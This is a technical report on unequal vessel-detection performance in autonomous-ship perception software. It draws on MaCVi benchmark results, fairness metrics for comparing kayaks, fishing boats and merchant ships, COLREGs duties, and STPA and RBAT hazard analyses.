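The most detailed recent figures come from the Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) competitions, where organisers score each team's software for small uncrewed vessels on the same test images.

In one 2025 task, the software had to label every pixel of a LaRS image as water, sky or obstacle. Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025) report in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* that the winner's labels overlapped with the correct ones by 98.3 per cent on average, but that the winner, WaterFormer, found only 88.0 per cent of the individual obstacles. Water and sky fill most of each image, so missing a buoy hardly changes the pixel score. The leading programs differed most on small obstacles. The runner-up was best at night and in rain, fog and sun glitter, but found only 79.8 per cent of obstacles overall, so a buyer who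 chose by the overall result would not get the best software for fog.

A harder task in the 2026 competition required software to outline and classify each object. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as panoptic quality, which combines how many objects the software finds with how well it outlines them. The winner scored 95.8 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles, but 37.7 for boats, buoys, swimmers and other separate objects. A specialised program that ran outside the competition scored 95.4 and 43.0 for the same two groups. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous.

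The biggest measured gap is between day and night. In another 2026 task, on a dataset called MULTIAQUA, teams received matching colour, thermal and lidar images, with daytime scenes for training and night scenes for the final test. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and actual pixels of moving obstacles:

| Software | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | 70.1 | 37.0 |
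| First place | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| Second place | 70.3 | 7.4 |
| Third place | 60.7 | 13.5 |

Missed boats and poor outlines both lower the overlap score, so an overlap of 7.4 per cent doesn't mean that the software missed 93 per cent of the boats. But the second- and third-placed programs, which looked similar to the reference by day, were far worse than it at night.

Strict scoring can also exaggerate how badly the software does with small objects, because it penalises errors of a pixel or two that rarely matter for avoiding a collision. The 2026 thermal-camera task used average precision, which rewards finding objects without false alarms. The score was averaged over ten levels of required overlap between the software's box and the correct one, from 50 to 95 per cent. Buoys and similar objects had a median size of only 8 by 19 pixels. Shifting a box of that size two pixels sideways reduces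 the overlap to 61 per cent, which fails at seven of the ten levels. The same shift on a ship 100 pixels wide leaves an overlap of 96 per cent. The winner scored 0.49 on average but 0.83 when 50 per cent overlap was enough. Even so, Kiefer and colleagues identify small objects as the main remaining difficulty.

None of these tasks can show whether software misses fishing boats more often than cargo ships, because each puts both in one class and the competitions publish only averages across them. The class is "vessel" in the thermal task, "dynamic obstacle" in MULTIAQUA, and "boat/ship" in LaRS, though LaRS does have separate classes for rowing boats and paddle boards.

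### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy for neglected objects is to make errors on them count for more in training. DSOS-Net, an entry to the 2026 task for small onboard computers, was first trained with a weight of 3 for obstacles and 1 for water and sky. It found 78.2 per cent of obstacles, and 56.7 per cent of its detections were correct. After further training with equal weights, it found 69.7 per cent of obstacles, and 62.6 per cent of its detections were correct. For every 100 obstacles, the version with the heavier weight found 8 or 9 more but produced about 18 more false alarms. Some of the difference may come from the extra training. The team submitted both versions, and the one that found fewer obstacles won because the ranking also counted false alarms.

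Developers can also show rare classes more often. The winner of the outlining task repeated each image according to the rarest class in it, by the factor

r = max(1, √(0.25 / f))

where f is the share of training images that contain the class. A class that appears in 1 per cent of images gets a factor of 5, while a class in 25 per cent or more gets no increase. Five times as many views of the same few swimmers are still the same swimmers, though, so the network may learn those pictures instead of learning what swimmers look like. The team also used a large network that had already learned from other images, so its score doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. Another team weighted the classes individually, but its score for separate objects was 30.9, down from 39.4 with the previous version of its system. The team suspected that its new pretrained network was worse at telling individual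 objects apart.

Altering training images has produced a clearer gain. The winner of the MULTIAQUA task darkened its daytime training images, reduced their contrast and added noise. According to the team, this nearly doubled the overall night score, and the program also had the best daytime score. The changes affect only training, so they add no computing time at sea. Developers can add fog in much the same way with the haze formula. Another team's software mostly missed small or rare obstacles in unusual light, so the team pasted about 30,000 cut-out obstacles into its training images. The first attempt failed, and the team had to train for nearly twice as long.

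Correcting labels can be just as effective. In the thermal task, the third-placed team fixed inconsistent markings of wind turbines and gained 0.027 in average precision, more than any other single technique in the competition. The corrections required human labour.

Thermal cameras reduce the problem of darkness but have fewer pixels. Liu and colleagues give a typical resolution of 640 by 512, so with the same field of view the six-metre boat one mile away would be less than two pixels wide. Teams in the thermal task made up for this with high-resolution processing and by combining many detectors:

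| Software | Average precision | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.31 | 32 |
| First place | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Second place | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Third place | 0.47 | 1.5 |

The first-placed program takes two to three minutes per image, during which a ship at 15 knots travels about a kilometre. The third-placed program is almost as accurate and much faster, so it could be useful on a ship. The teams used different computers, but that does not explain a speed difference of this size. Using small onboard hardware also reduces accuracy. On LaRS, the best 2025 program for such hardware found 67.9 per cent of obstacles, compared with 88.0 per cent for WaterFormer.

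Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors fail on different occasions. If a camera and a radar each miss 30 per cent of small boats independently, both miss the same boat 9 per cent of the time. But suppose each misses 10 per cent in calm weather and 50 per cent in rough weather, and the two are equally common. Each sensor still misses 30 per cent on average. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same boat 13 per cent of the time overall and 25 per cent of the time in rough weather. A white fibreglass boat without AIS is hard for every sensor to detect in fog and high waves.

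All the MULTIAQUA teams had thermal and lidar data, which need no daylight, but two of the three programs still failed badly at night. They had trained only on images taken in daylight, when the colour camera works well, and probably learned to depend on it. Programs that combine sensors therefore need training examples in which one sensor's data is poor or missing.

Training for the worst-performing group changes the goal itself. Instead of the average error, the computer minimises the largest group error:

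minimise max(e₁, e₂, …)

In the earlier example, this rule would reject the adjustment that raised the miss rate for fishing boats from 20 to 35 per cent, even though it helped cargo ships. The rule usually makes average performance somewhat worse. It also requires labels for the groups, so researchers would have to relabel the images in WUTDet to apply it to fishing boats. And if the worst group consists of boats that are invisible in the images, the computer keeps adjusting the network for errors it cannot reduce, which worsens performance on the other groups.

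### Which gaps better data can close

A practical test is to have a trained person look for the boat in the same recording. If they can find it, the information is there, and more examples or better training should help. If they can't, the software needs another sensor, a stronger signal from the boat, or a shorter distance to it.

By this test, most misses in the camera benchmarks are data and software problems, because people marked the correct answers by looking at the images. WaterFormer missed one obstacle in eight, but the people who labelled the images could see those obstacles. The weaker performance at night in MULTIAQUA is also partly a data problem, since training on darkened images improved it.

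The benchmarks are much less useful for measuring gaps caused by physics. If annotators can't see a boat in fog, they don't label it, so software loses no points for missing it. Nanda and colleagues removed the images with the worst glare and lighting, and Liang and colleagues removed severely blurred ones. This was reasonable because wrong labels harm training, but a detector will score better on the remaining images than it performs at sea. To measure the physical gap, testers need to know a boat's position from another source, such as an onboard satellite positioning receiver, and record when each sensor first detects the boat.

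More data can train software to recognise the flickering radar echo of a wooden boat among waves, but it cannot make fibreglass reflect radar. A radar reflector helps if the boat's owner fits one. The ship can also slow down. If no sensor detects a drifting boat beyond half a nautical mile, slowing from 15 knots to 7.5 gives the ship four minutes instead of two before it reaches the boat.

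## Measuring unequal performance and judging which differences are wrong

Slowing down gives a ship more time to avoid the boats that its software detects late, but its owner first has to know which boats those are. An overall detection rate does not reveal this. Suppose a test covers 1,000 encounters in which another vessel is on course to collide with the ship:

| Vessel | Encounters | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
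|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Fishing boats | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Kayaks | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 25 | 97.5% |

Kayaks make up 2 per cent of the encounters but account for 8 of the 25 misses, nearly as many as the 900 merchant ships do. If the software detected no kayaks at all, the overall detection rate would fall only to 96.3 per cent.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured an almost identical gap in a real network that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. It classified 97.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but only 60.0 per cent of those in its worst group. It classified every training photograph correctly, so a developer who checks a detector only on its training images may find no gap.

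Pedestrian detectors for road vehicles have a similar problem with small people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of images, and in 30 of the 32 combinations the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults.

### Only timely detection counts

In the drifting-boat example, the software has to detect the boat at least 0.75 nautical miles away if the operator needs a minute to respond. A detection at 0.3 miles counts as a success in most benchmarks, but it comes too late for the ship to turn.

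Suppose the software detected 12 kayaks and 72 fishing boats, but detected 5 of those kayaks and 10 of those fishing boats only within 0.75 miles. If late detections count as misses, the detection rate falls from 60 to 35 per cent for kayaks and from 90 to 77.5 per cent for fishing boats. The overall rate falls only from 97.5 to 96 per cent.

The rules support this way of counting. Rule 8 of the COLREGs, reprinted in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), calls for action "in ample time" where circumstances allow, and IMO's Code calls for timely decisions to change course or speed. The cut-off distance must be based on the ship's own speed, turning ability and response time, so the same detector can have a higher miss rate on a faster ship.

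The software also has to place the boat at the right distance. A camera system estimates distance from the bottom edge of the vessel in the image, but a detection box can overlap the vessel well while its bottom edge is slightly off. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) argues that this is partly why the usual scores fail at sea. For a camera 20 metres above the water, with the resolution and field of view used for *ABOShips*, the waterline of a boat one nautical mile away is about 16 pixels below the horizontal. If the box ends two pixels too high, the boat appears about 260 metres farther away than it is, a distance the ship covers in 34 seconds.

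### Four ways to compare groups

Fairness researchers mostly study decisions about people, such as loans and bail, but their measures also work for vessels. The simplest is to require equal miss rates:

miss rate of group g = missed vessels in g ÷ all vessels in g

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a fairness criterion called equal opportunity. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. Applied to ship navigation, it means that the system should be equally likely to detect every vessel that is actually there.

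*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between groups of pedestrians by subtracting one miss rate from the other. The same calculation for kayaks and merchant ships gives a gap of 40 − 1 = 39 percentage points. Publishing both rates as well is better, because with rates of 2 and 1 per cent, one group is twice as likely to go undetected even though the gap is only one point.

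Equal false-alarm rates are harder to define. A wave that the software mistakes for a boat belongs to no vessel group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues left false alarms out of their comparison for the same reason, since a detection with nobody there has no posture. Testers can count such errors per hour and report them by sea state. For real vessels, a false alarm can mean a manoeuvre to avoid one that would have passed safely:

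false-alarm rate of group g = needless manoeuvres for g ÷ safe passes by g

Hardt and colleagues use the term "equalized odds" when both the miss rates and the false-alarm rates are equal across groups.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which passes testers include. Ten needless manoeuvres in 1,000 safe passes is a rate of 1 per cent. If 900 of those passes were many miles away and all ten manoeuvres happened in the other 100, the rate among those 100 is 10 per cent. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same problem with measuring error in bail decisions, where a group's false-positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group. Testers therefore have to compare passes at similar distances.

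Worst-group performance is the highest miss rate of any group:

worst-group miss rate = max(m₁, m₂, …)

In the example, the worst-group miss rate is 40 per cent, the rate for kayaks. This measure ignores every other group, so the miss rate for merchant ships could rise from 1 to 39 per cent without changing it. It is also sensitive to bad labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that training for the worst group can go wrong when one group's labels are much noisier than the rest. Bad labels can distort measurement too. If annotators have marked wave crests as kayaks, a detector that correctly ignores the waves appears to miss kayaks.

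The measure closest to what people at sea care about is equal collision risk per encounter:

collision risk of group g = m_g × c_g

Here m_g is the share of encounters in which the software detects the vessel too late or not at all, and c_g is the share of those encounters that end in a collision. This is a special case of the expected loss per group that Sagawa and colleagues use, with a loss of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

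Equal miss rates do not guarantee equal risk. Suppose the software misses 10 per cent of motorboats and 10 per cent of kayaks, and no human supervisor on the ship intervenes. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the missed motorboats fail to get out of the way, compared with half of the missed kayaks. The collision risk is then 0.5 per cent for a motorboat and 5 per cent for a kayak. To equalise the risks while leaving the motorboats' risk unchanged, the software would have to miss only 1 per cent of kayaks. Even then the harm might differ, because a collision that dents a larger boat can kill a kayaker.

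### When the measures conflict

The best-known conflict between fairness measures arose over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that journalists at ProPublica found the program wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

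Both findings could be true. Chouldechova showed that the quantities are connected by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false-alarm rate, FNR the miss rate, PPV the share of alarms that are correct, and p the share of real cases in the group. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same, the groups cannot have both the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate.

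A ship's detector meets this problem when it decides whether an echo is a vessel. Suppose half of all large echoes come from vessels, but only a tenth of small echoes do, and the rest are waves, birds and driftwood. For both sizes, the detector misses 10 per cent of the vessels and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of everything else:

| | Vessels | Other objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
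|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large echoes | 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1,000 small echoes | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but half of the small-boat alarms are false. An operator may learn to ignore these alarms, in which case small boats lose the benefit of equal detection. To make the small-boat alarms 90 per cent correct without missing more boats, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 to 1.1 per cent for small echoes, where such a cut is hardest to achieve.

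Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. On a ship, it would apply to a display that shows "70 per cent likely to be a vessel". Ideally, such figures would be correct for both large and small echoes, real vessels would get the same average score in both groups, and so would non-vessels. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or real vessels are equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if one of these special cases is close to true.

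The practical conflict is over the detection threshold, the confidence at which software treats something as a vessel. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of one pedestrian detector, ALFNet, rose from 7 to 61 per cent.

Suppose lowering the threshold in the 1,000-encounter example finds 16 of the 20 kayaks instead of 12, but raises the number of needless manoeuvres from 10 to 60. Some of the extra 50 will break the rule that a stand-on vessel must hold its course, which endangers nearby ships. If one in 20 missed kayaks is hit, finding four more prevents 0.2 collisions on average. The lower threshold is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 250 of the extra manoeuvres causes a collision of similar severity. The rate is more likely to be that low on the open sea than in a crowded strait.

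Using a separate threshold for each group helps only partly. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering one group's threshold brought its false-positive rate level with the other group's, but equalising these rates still conflicts with making alarms equally reliable for both groups. Software at sea also can't apply a kayak threshold to an object it has not yet recognised as a kayak, so it has to use a substitute, such as echo strength or the object's size in the image.

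A better way to ease the conflict is to make false alarms less disruptive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. The ship could likewise respond to a faint echo by pointing a thermal camera at it or slowing down, and use a higher threshold for turning. The COLREGs support this caution. Rule 7 requires a vessel in doubt to assume that a risk of collision exists, and Rule 8 requires it to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation.

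### Equality is not enough

Miss rates can also be equal but high. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a program can meet their definition trivially by giving the same answer every time. At sea, such a program would either never report a vessel or report every wave as a vessel.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses "levelling down", in which a system becomes more equal because the better-off groups do worse. Some philosophers who value equality for its own sake accept that levelling down is better in one respect. Levelling down is hard to defend in collision avoidance, because kayakers gain nothing when the software starts failing to detect tankers.

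It therefore works better to treat inequality as a warning sign than to make equality the goal. A sound requirement would set a maximum rate of late or missed detections for every group and limit needless manoeuvres. A large gap between groups would still be a reason to investigate, even if every group met that maximum. More accurate software can also be fairer. Of the eight pedestrian detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps between groups for every attribute they studied.

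### How many kayaks are enough?

With 12 of 20 kayaks detected, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 36 to 81 per cent, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The interval for merchant ships is about 98.1 to 99.5 per cent. Twenty kayaks are therefore enough to show that a gap exists, but too few to measure its size precisely.

They are also far too few to approve a detector. Even if the software had found all 20, its true miss rate for kayaks could still be as high as 14 per cent. For a miss rate of m, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. To support a claim that m is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent when m is 0.01:

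0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

The test therefore requires about 300 kayak encounters without a miss, or roughly 470 if the software misses one. If kayaks make up 2 per cent of encounters, a ship needs about 15,000 encounters to meet 300 kayaks. Staged trials are quicker, but 300 video frames of one kayak on one sunny afternoon do not count as 300 encounters, because a detector that misses the kayak in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

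Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, assuming enough data in every group to estimate the rates very accurately. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. With 194,909 pedestrians, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so they also calculated an effect size that does not depend on the number of people:

h = 2 × |arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂|

They mark h values of 0.6 or more as high. The difference between kayaks and merchant ships in the example gives 1.17. But miss rates of 2 and 1 per cent give only 0.08, although the higher rate means twice as many undetected vessels. A small h therefore does not prove that a difference is harmless.

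### Choosing the groups

*ABOShips* distinguishes nine types of vessel. Combining these with three sizes, four kinds of weather and three levels of light gives 324 groups. Testing each group in 300 encounters would require 97,200 encounters, and some combinations rarely occur.

Reporting each factor separately is easier but can hide the most dangerous combination of factors. Suppose a detector misses 4 of 100 small boats by day, 6 of 10 small boats at night, and 1 of 90 merchant ships at night. Its miss rate is 9 per cent for small boats and 7 per cent at night, but neither figure shows that it misses 60 per cent of small boats at night.

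Merging groups can do the same. If the developer in the first example combines kayaks and fishing boats as "small craft", the detection rate for the merged group is 84 per cent, and the 60 per cent rate for kayaks no longer appears in the report.

Dividing vessels into too many small groups creates the opposite error. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 10 per cent in each of 20 groups, and testers record 20 encounters per group. The chance that at least one group shows a miss rate of 25 per cent or more is about 59 per cent. The worst group's figure can therefore be high by chance alone.

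As a reasonable compromise, testers can choose a few groups before the test, based on known causes of failure. Sagawa and colleagues did this in their main experiments, using four or six groups defined by features they expected to mislead the network. For ships, testers could group vessels by what the sensors respond to, such as hull material, height above the water and whether they carry AIS, then add a few difficult combinations, such as small wooden boats in fog and unlit boats at night. If the system performs worse than expected on a group, they can collect more encounters with vessels in that group.

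Comparing vessels that appear the same size in the image can help explain a gap in detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on pedestrians who appeared larger in the image to check whether posture still mattered. Testers could similarly compare kayaks with distant merchant ships that cover as many pixels. If the gap disappears, image size is the likely cause, but that does not justify the misses, since the kayaker is still in the ship's path.

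### Differences that the collision rules require

The COLREGs forbid a ship to treat all vessels alike. Under Rule 18, which applies to vessels in sight of one another:

- A power-driven vessel keeps clear of vessels that are sailing, fishing, not under command or restricted in their ability to manoeuvre.
- A sailing vessel keeps clear of vessels that are fishing, not under command or restricted.
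- A fishing vessel keeps clear, as far as possible, of vessels that are not under command or restricted.

A vessel not under command cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance, such as a broken rudder. A vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre is hampered by its work, such as laying a cable. The rules for narrow channels, traffic separation schemes and overtaking can change which vessel must give way.

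A classification error can make the software assign the duty to give way to the wrong vessel. Suppose a trawler approaches from a cargo ship's port side. Under the ordinary crossing rule, the trawler would have to keep clear, but if it is towing a net, the cargo ship must do so. If the software mistakes the trawler for an ordinary motor vessel, the cargo ship holds its course while the trawler's crew rightly expect the cargo ship to turn. If the two would meet in 12 minutes and the software waits six before concluding that the trawler is not acting, the cargo ship has only six minutes left to keep clear.

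Mistaking a fishing boat on its way home for one that is fishing is usually less dangerous than the reverse, but if the software gives way to it, both vessels may turn at once.

To prevent these errors, the software has to recognise the lights and shapes that vessels display to show their status, as well as the hull. Under Rule 3, as published by NOAA, a vessel counts as fishing only while its gear restricts its ability to manoeuvre, and trolling lines do not qualify. A sailing boat using its engine counts as power-driven. Testers should count errors that change the ship's duty separately from harmless ones, such as confusing a tanker with a container ship.

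Rule 18 justifies manoeuvring differently around different types of vessel, but not detecting some vessels later than others, because a ship cannot keep clear of a trawler that its software has not detected. The rule gives no priority to a kayak, which is neither power-driven nor sailing. But a kayak is still a vessel under Rule 3, which covers every watercraft that can carry people or goods, so the general duties to keep a lookout, go at a safe speed and avoid collisions protect kayakers as well.

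### Coexistence without privilege

Two provisions of IMO's Code help determine who should bear the burden of poor detection. Paragraph 1.3.2 sets an objective of safe coexistence, which applies whether a ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated. Under paragraph 8.1.1, an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships".

Suppose a ferry's software cannot detect fishing boats that lack AIS, and its operator asks every boat in the bay to carry a transponder. The transponders may well save lives. But if the ferry sails at full speed on the assumption that every boat has one, the fishermen bear the burden of the ferry's weakness, and the ferry has a privilege that a crewed ferry lacks. The operator also cannot claim the status of a restricted vessel, which depends on the nature of a ship's work, not on the quality of its sensors.

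This argument is limited because paragraph 8.1.1 concerns how an applicant describes the ship's operations, and neither provision sets a maximum miss rate for any class of vessel.

The Code does aim for the safety expected of a conventional ship, which suggests comparing the software with a human lookout. An average can mislead here too:

| Misses | Merchant ships (900) | Fishing boats (80) | Kayaks (20) | Total |
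|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lookout | 26 | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| Software | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |

The software misses 15 fewer vessels overall, but all of the improvement goes to merchant ships, whose crews can often still get out of the way, while kayakers are worse off than before. If half of the missed kayaks end in a collision but only 1 in 50 of the missed merchant ships does, the software causes about 0.7 more collisions per 1,000 encounters. With other collision rates, it could reduce the total, which would strengthen an owner's argument that it is safer. Even then, the kayakers would bear a new risk for other people's benefit, and the owner should at least have to show that the software cannot reasonably do better for them.

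### Should small craft make themselves visible?

Shipowners can reply that small boats share the responsibility. Lights and radar reflectors are cheap compared with redesigning a ship's sensors, and the people in a small boat face the most danger in a collision. The COLREGs also forbid vessels under 20 metres to impede a ship that can navigate safely only within a narrow channel, or the safe passage of a power-driven vessel following a traffic lane. Rule 5 requires every vessel, including a kayak, to keep a lookout.

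But the rules require only weak lights on small craft. The masthead light of a ship of 50 metres or more must be visible for 6 miles, while the sidelights of a boat under 12 metres must be visible for only 1 mile. Even if the software detects those sidelights at 1 mile, the 200-metre ship has only one minute to spare after taking one minute to respond and then turning. A sailing boat under seven metres that cannot practicably carry the usual lights needs only a torch, which its crew must show in time to prevent a collision. The crew may expect an officer to notice the torch, but the software may not have been trained on examples of a torch waved from a dark boat.

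Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances. It makes no exception for boats that are hard to see. Rule 6 requires ships with radar to consider, when choosing a safe speed, that radar may not detect small vessels at an adequate range. Under Rule 8, a ship whose passage others must not impede still has to follow the steering rules when there is a risk of collision.

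The visibility argument is therefore strongest for boats that break the rules and weak for boats that follow them. A boat that is not required to carry AIS does nothing wrong by sailing without it. For each missed boat, testers could record whether it showed the required lights and whether a trained person could have found it in the ship's sensor data. Missing an unlit kayak on a dark night may be excusable if no available sensor could have detected it and the ship was moving slowly enough for the conditions. The missing light does not excuse the failure if the thermal camera recorded the paddler and the software misclassified the image as a wave.

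## Assessing both problems as hazards

IMO's Code defines hazards as situations that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. A detector that mistakes paddlers for waves is a software weakness rather than a situation, and it threatens nobody while the ship is alone on the ocean. The hazard arises when a kayak lies ahead and the ship is already too close to turn away. A hazard analysis therefore treats unequal detection as one cause of the hazard and a takeover that comes too late as a failed safeguard.

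How analysts word a hazard affects which remedies they think of. If they name the hazard "biased detector", they will mostly look for ways to improve the detector. If they name it "ship too close to another vessel to avoid it", they will also consider a lower speed, another sensor, and an operator who can see the other vessel without the detector's help.

### A fishing boat in an STPA

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. They look for orders that would be unsafe in a given situation, then for reasons a person or computer might give them.

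In this example, the same 200-metre cargo ship is travelling at 15 knots, with software steering and a remote operator supervising. Ahead, two people in a nine-metre wooden boat without AIS are hauling in a net. As before, the ship must begin its turn at least 0.5 nautical miles from the boat, and the software must detect the boat at 0.75 nautical miles to give the operator a minute.

The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent: death or injury on either vessel, damage to either vessel, and pollution. They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. One is that the ship is heading for another vessel and is too close to avoid it. Another is that the ship turns into shallow water or into the path of a third vessel. Without the second hazard, a wild turn would look like a good solution to the first.

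They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. The operator can override the software, which controls the rudder and engine. The software receives data from radar and cameras and sends the operator a list of objects along with some video. The operator's idea of the situation comes largely from that list, so the operator will often be unaware of a boat that is missing from it.

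Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues (2019), in *A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase*, set out four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. It may be missing or ignored, it may be the wrong action, it may come too early or too late, or it may last too long or not long enough. Applied to the fishing boat, these give the following unsafe control actions:

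| | Software's avoiding turn | Operator's override |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The ship holds its course towards the boat | The operator leaves the software in control although it is not turning |
| Given wrongly | The ship turns towards the boat or a third vessel | The operator cancels a turn that would have cleared the boat |
| Given too late | The turn begins less than 0.5 miles away | The operator takes control less than 0.5 miles away |
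| Ended too soon | The ship returns to its route before it is clear | The operator hands back control while the software still has no record of the boat |

For each entry, the analysts write causal scenarios, which are short accounts of how it could come about:

- **No avoiding turn:** The tracking program discards the boat's flickering radar echo as a wave, and the camera detector, which has learned from few wooden boats, finds nothing.
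- **Late turn:** The detector recognises the boat only at 0.4 miles.
- **Override not given:** No alert sounds because the software has no boat to report. The operator looks at the object list and sees open water.
- **Override given wrongly:** The software detects the boat and begins a correct turn, but the operator cannot make out the boat on the video, takes the turn for a fault and steers back.

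Unequal detection causes the first two directly. It also contributes to the third, because the operator relies on the software's list. The fourth shows that people can have more trouble seeing small boats too. Analysts who studied the detector and the operator separately could easily miss these links.

The scenarios then become requirements. The software must detect wooden boats under ten metres at 0.75 miles or more, and the requirement must state the maximum share it may detect late or miss. The operator must have a camera feed that does not pass through the detector, and the display must show which object a turn is meant to avoid. After an override, the software must not resume its route until the operator hands back control.

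If the detector cannot meet the first requirement, the ship can slow down, but halving its speed to 7.5 knots only reduces the necessary detection distance from 0.75 to about 0.63 miles. The ship covers 0.125 miles instead of 0.25 during the operator's minute, but it still needs half a mile to turn, because a ship's turn takes up roughly the same distance at low speed as at high speed.

STPA does not rank these scenarios or estimate how often they occur. It also does not require the analysts to include a wooden boat in a scenario. If they had used a container ship instead, they would probably have written that the software must detect "vessels" at 0.75 miles. A detector with good average performance could meet that requirement even if it detected wooden boats poorly.

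### The same boat in RBAT

The classification society DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which produces a risk rating, for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into five parts with 19 steps.

The analysts describe the automation by breaking the voyage down into phases, operations and control actions, and naming one person or program responsible for each action. Detecting the fishing boat falls under the phase "transit to location" and the operation "navigate along coast", and the program responsible for it is the situational awareness system.

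**Hazard analysis.** Analysts look for unsafe conditions using eight guidewords, such as "not provided" and "too early/late". Pairing these with six categories of cause gives 48 combinations for each function, although many turn out to be equivalent or harmless. Here the unsafe condition is that the system does not report the boat. The cause is a systematic failure, because the system lacks the ability to do so and nothing has broken.

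The analysts also choose an enabling condition, which must be present for the accident to happen. The standard list has separate entries for large ships, for pleasure craft that manoeuvre well or badly, and for swimmers and surfers, but none for small working fishing boats. The closest entry is for craft with restricted or lost manoeuvrability, while fishing equipment is listed with logs and barrels as a floating object. Analysts who use the list without adding to it could leave out the boat in this example.

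Finally, they rate the worst credible outcome if no safeguard works. If the boat sinks and both people die, the rating is "catastrophic", which means more than one death.

**Mitigation analysis** determines how much credit each safeguard gets. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) initially rates the effectiveness of a control system with ordinary redundancy as "moderate", then raises the rating by one level for each independent layer of protection. A layer counts only if it would prevent the loss whatever caused the failure.

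**Risk evaluation.** The analysts look up the effectiveness and the severity in a matrix. For fatal accidents, it gives these ratings:

| Effectiveness | Independent layers | Risk with one death | Risk with several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | High | High |
| Medium | 1 | High | High |
| High | 2 | Medium | High |
| Very high | 3 | Medium | Medium |

A high risk must come down whatever the cost, and a medium risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable.

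Suppose the designers claim three layers: the operator's override, a collision alarm in the radar, and a fallback state that stops the ship. If all three count, the risk is medium. But EMSA requires analysts to check that each layer is independent of the original cause and of the other layers, and that people can realistically do their part. The radar alarm depends on the echo that the tracking program has discarded. The operator works from the object list, which does not contain the boat. The ship enters its fallback state only if it detects a problem, and it has not detected one. None of the three layers qualifies, so the effectiveness drops to moderate and the risk rises to high.

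In *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (2025), Hoem and Kvinnesland describe a change that makes this mistake less likely. Analysts must now assume that a failing system may give no warning, so every safeguard needs its own way of detecting the danger. An operator who waits for an alert from the same software would not qualify as a safeguard. In tests and real projects, the mitigation analysis was the hardest part of the method to carry out.

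**Risk control.** The designers could give the operator an unprocessed thermal picture to watch continuously. Even if that qualifies as an independent layer, the risk remains high because two people are in the boat, so the designers need further independent layers or a route that avoids the fishing grounds. They also have to record their assumptions, such as that the operator can spot a wooden boat on the thermal picture at 0.75 miles. Hoem and Kvinnesland treat such assumptions as safety requirements, because a safeguard may not work if the assumption behind it is false.

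### Fewer safeguards against rare encounters

RBAT also accounts for how often the enabling condition is present. Kvinnesland and colleagues call exposure low if the condition is present for less than 1 per cent of operating time in a phase, medium from 1 to 10 per cent, and high above 10 per cent. Each level has its own risk matrix. In their harbour example, exposure to ship traffic is high but exposure to sailing and rowing boats is medium, so analysts use different matrices to judge collisions with the two groups.

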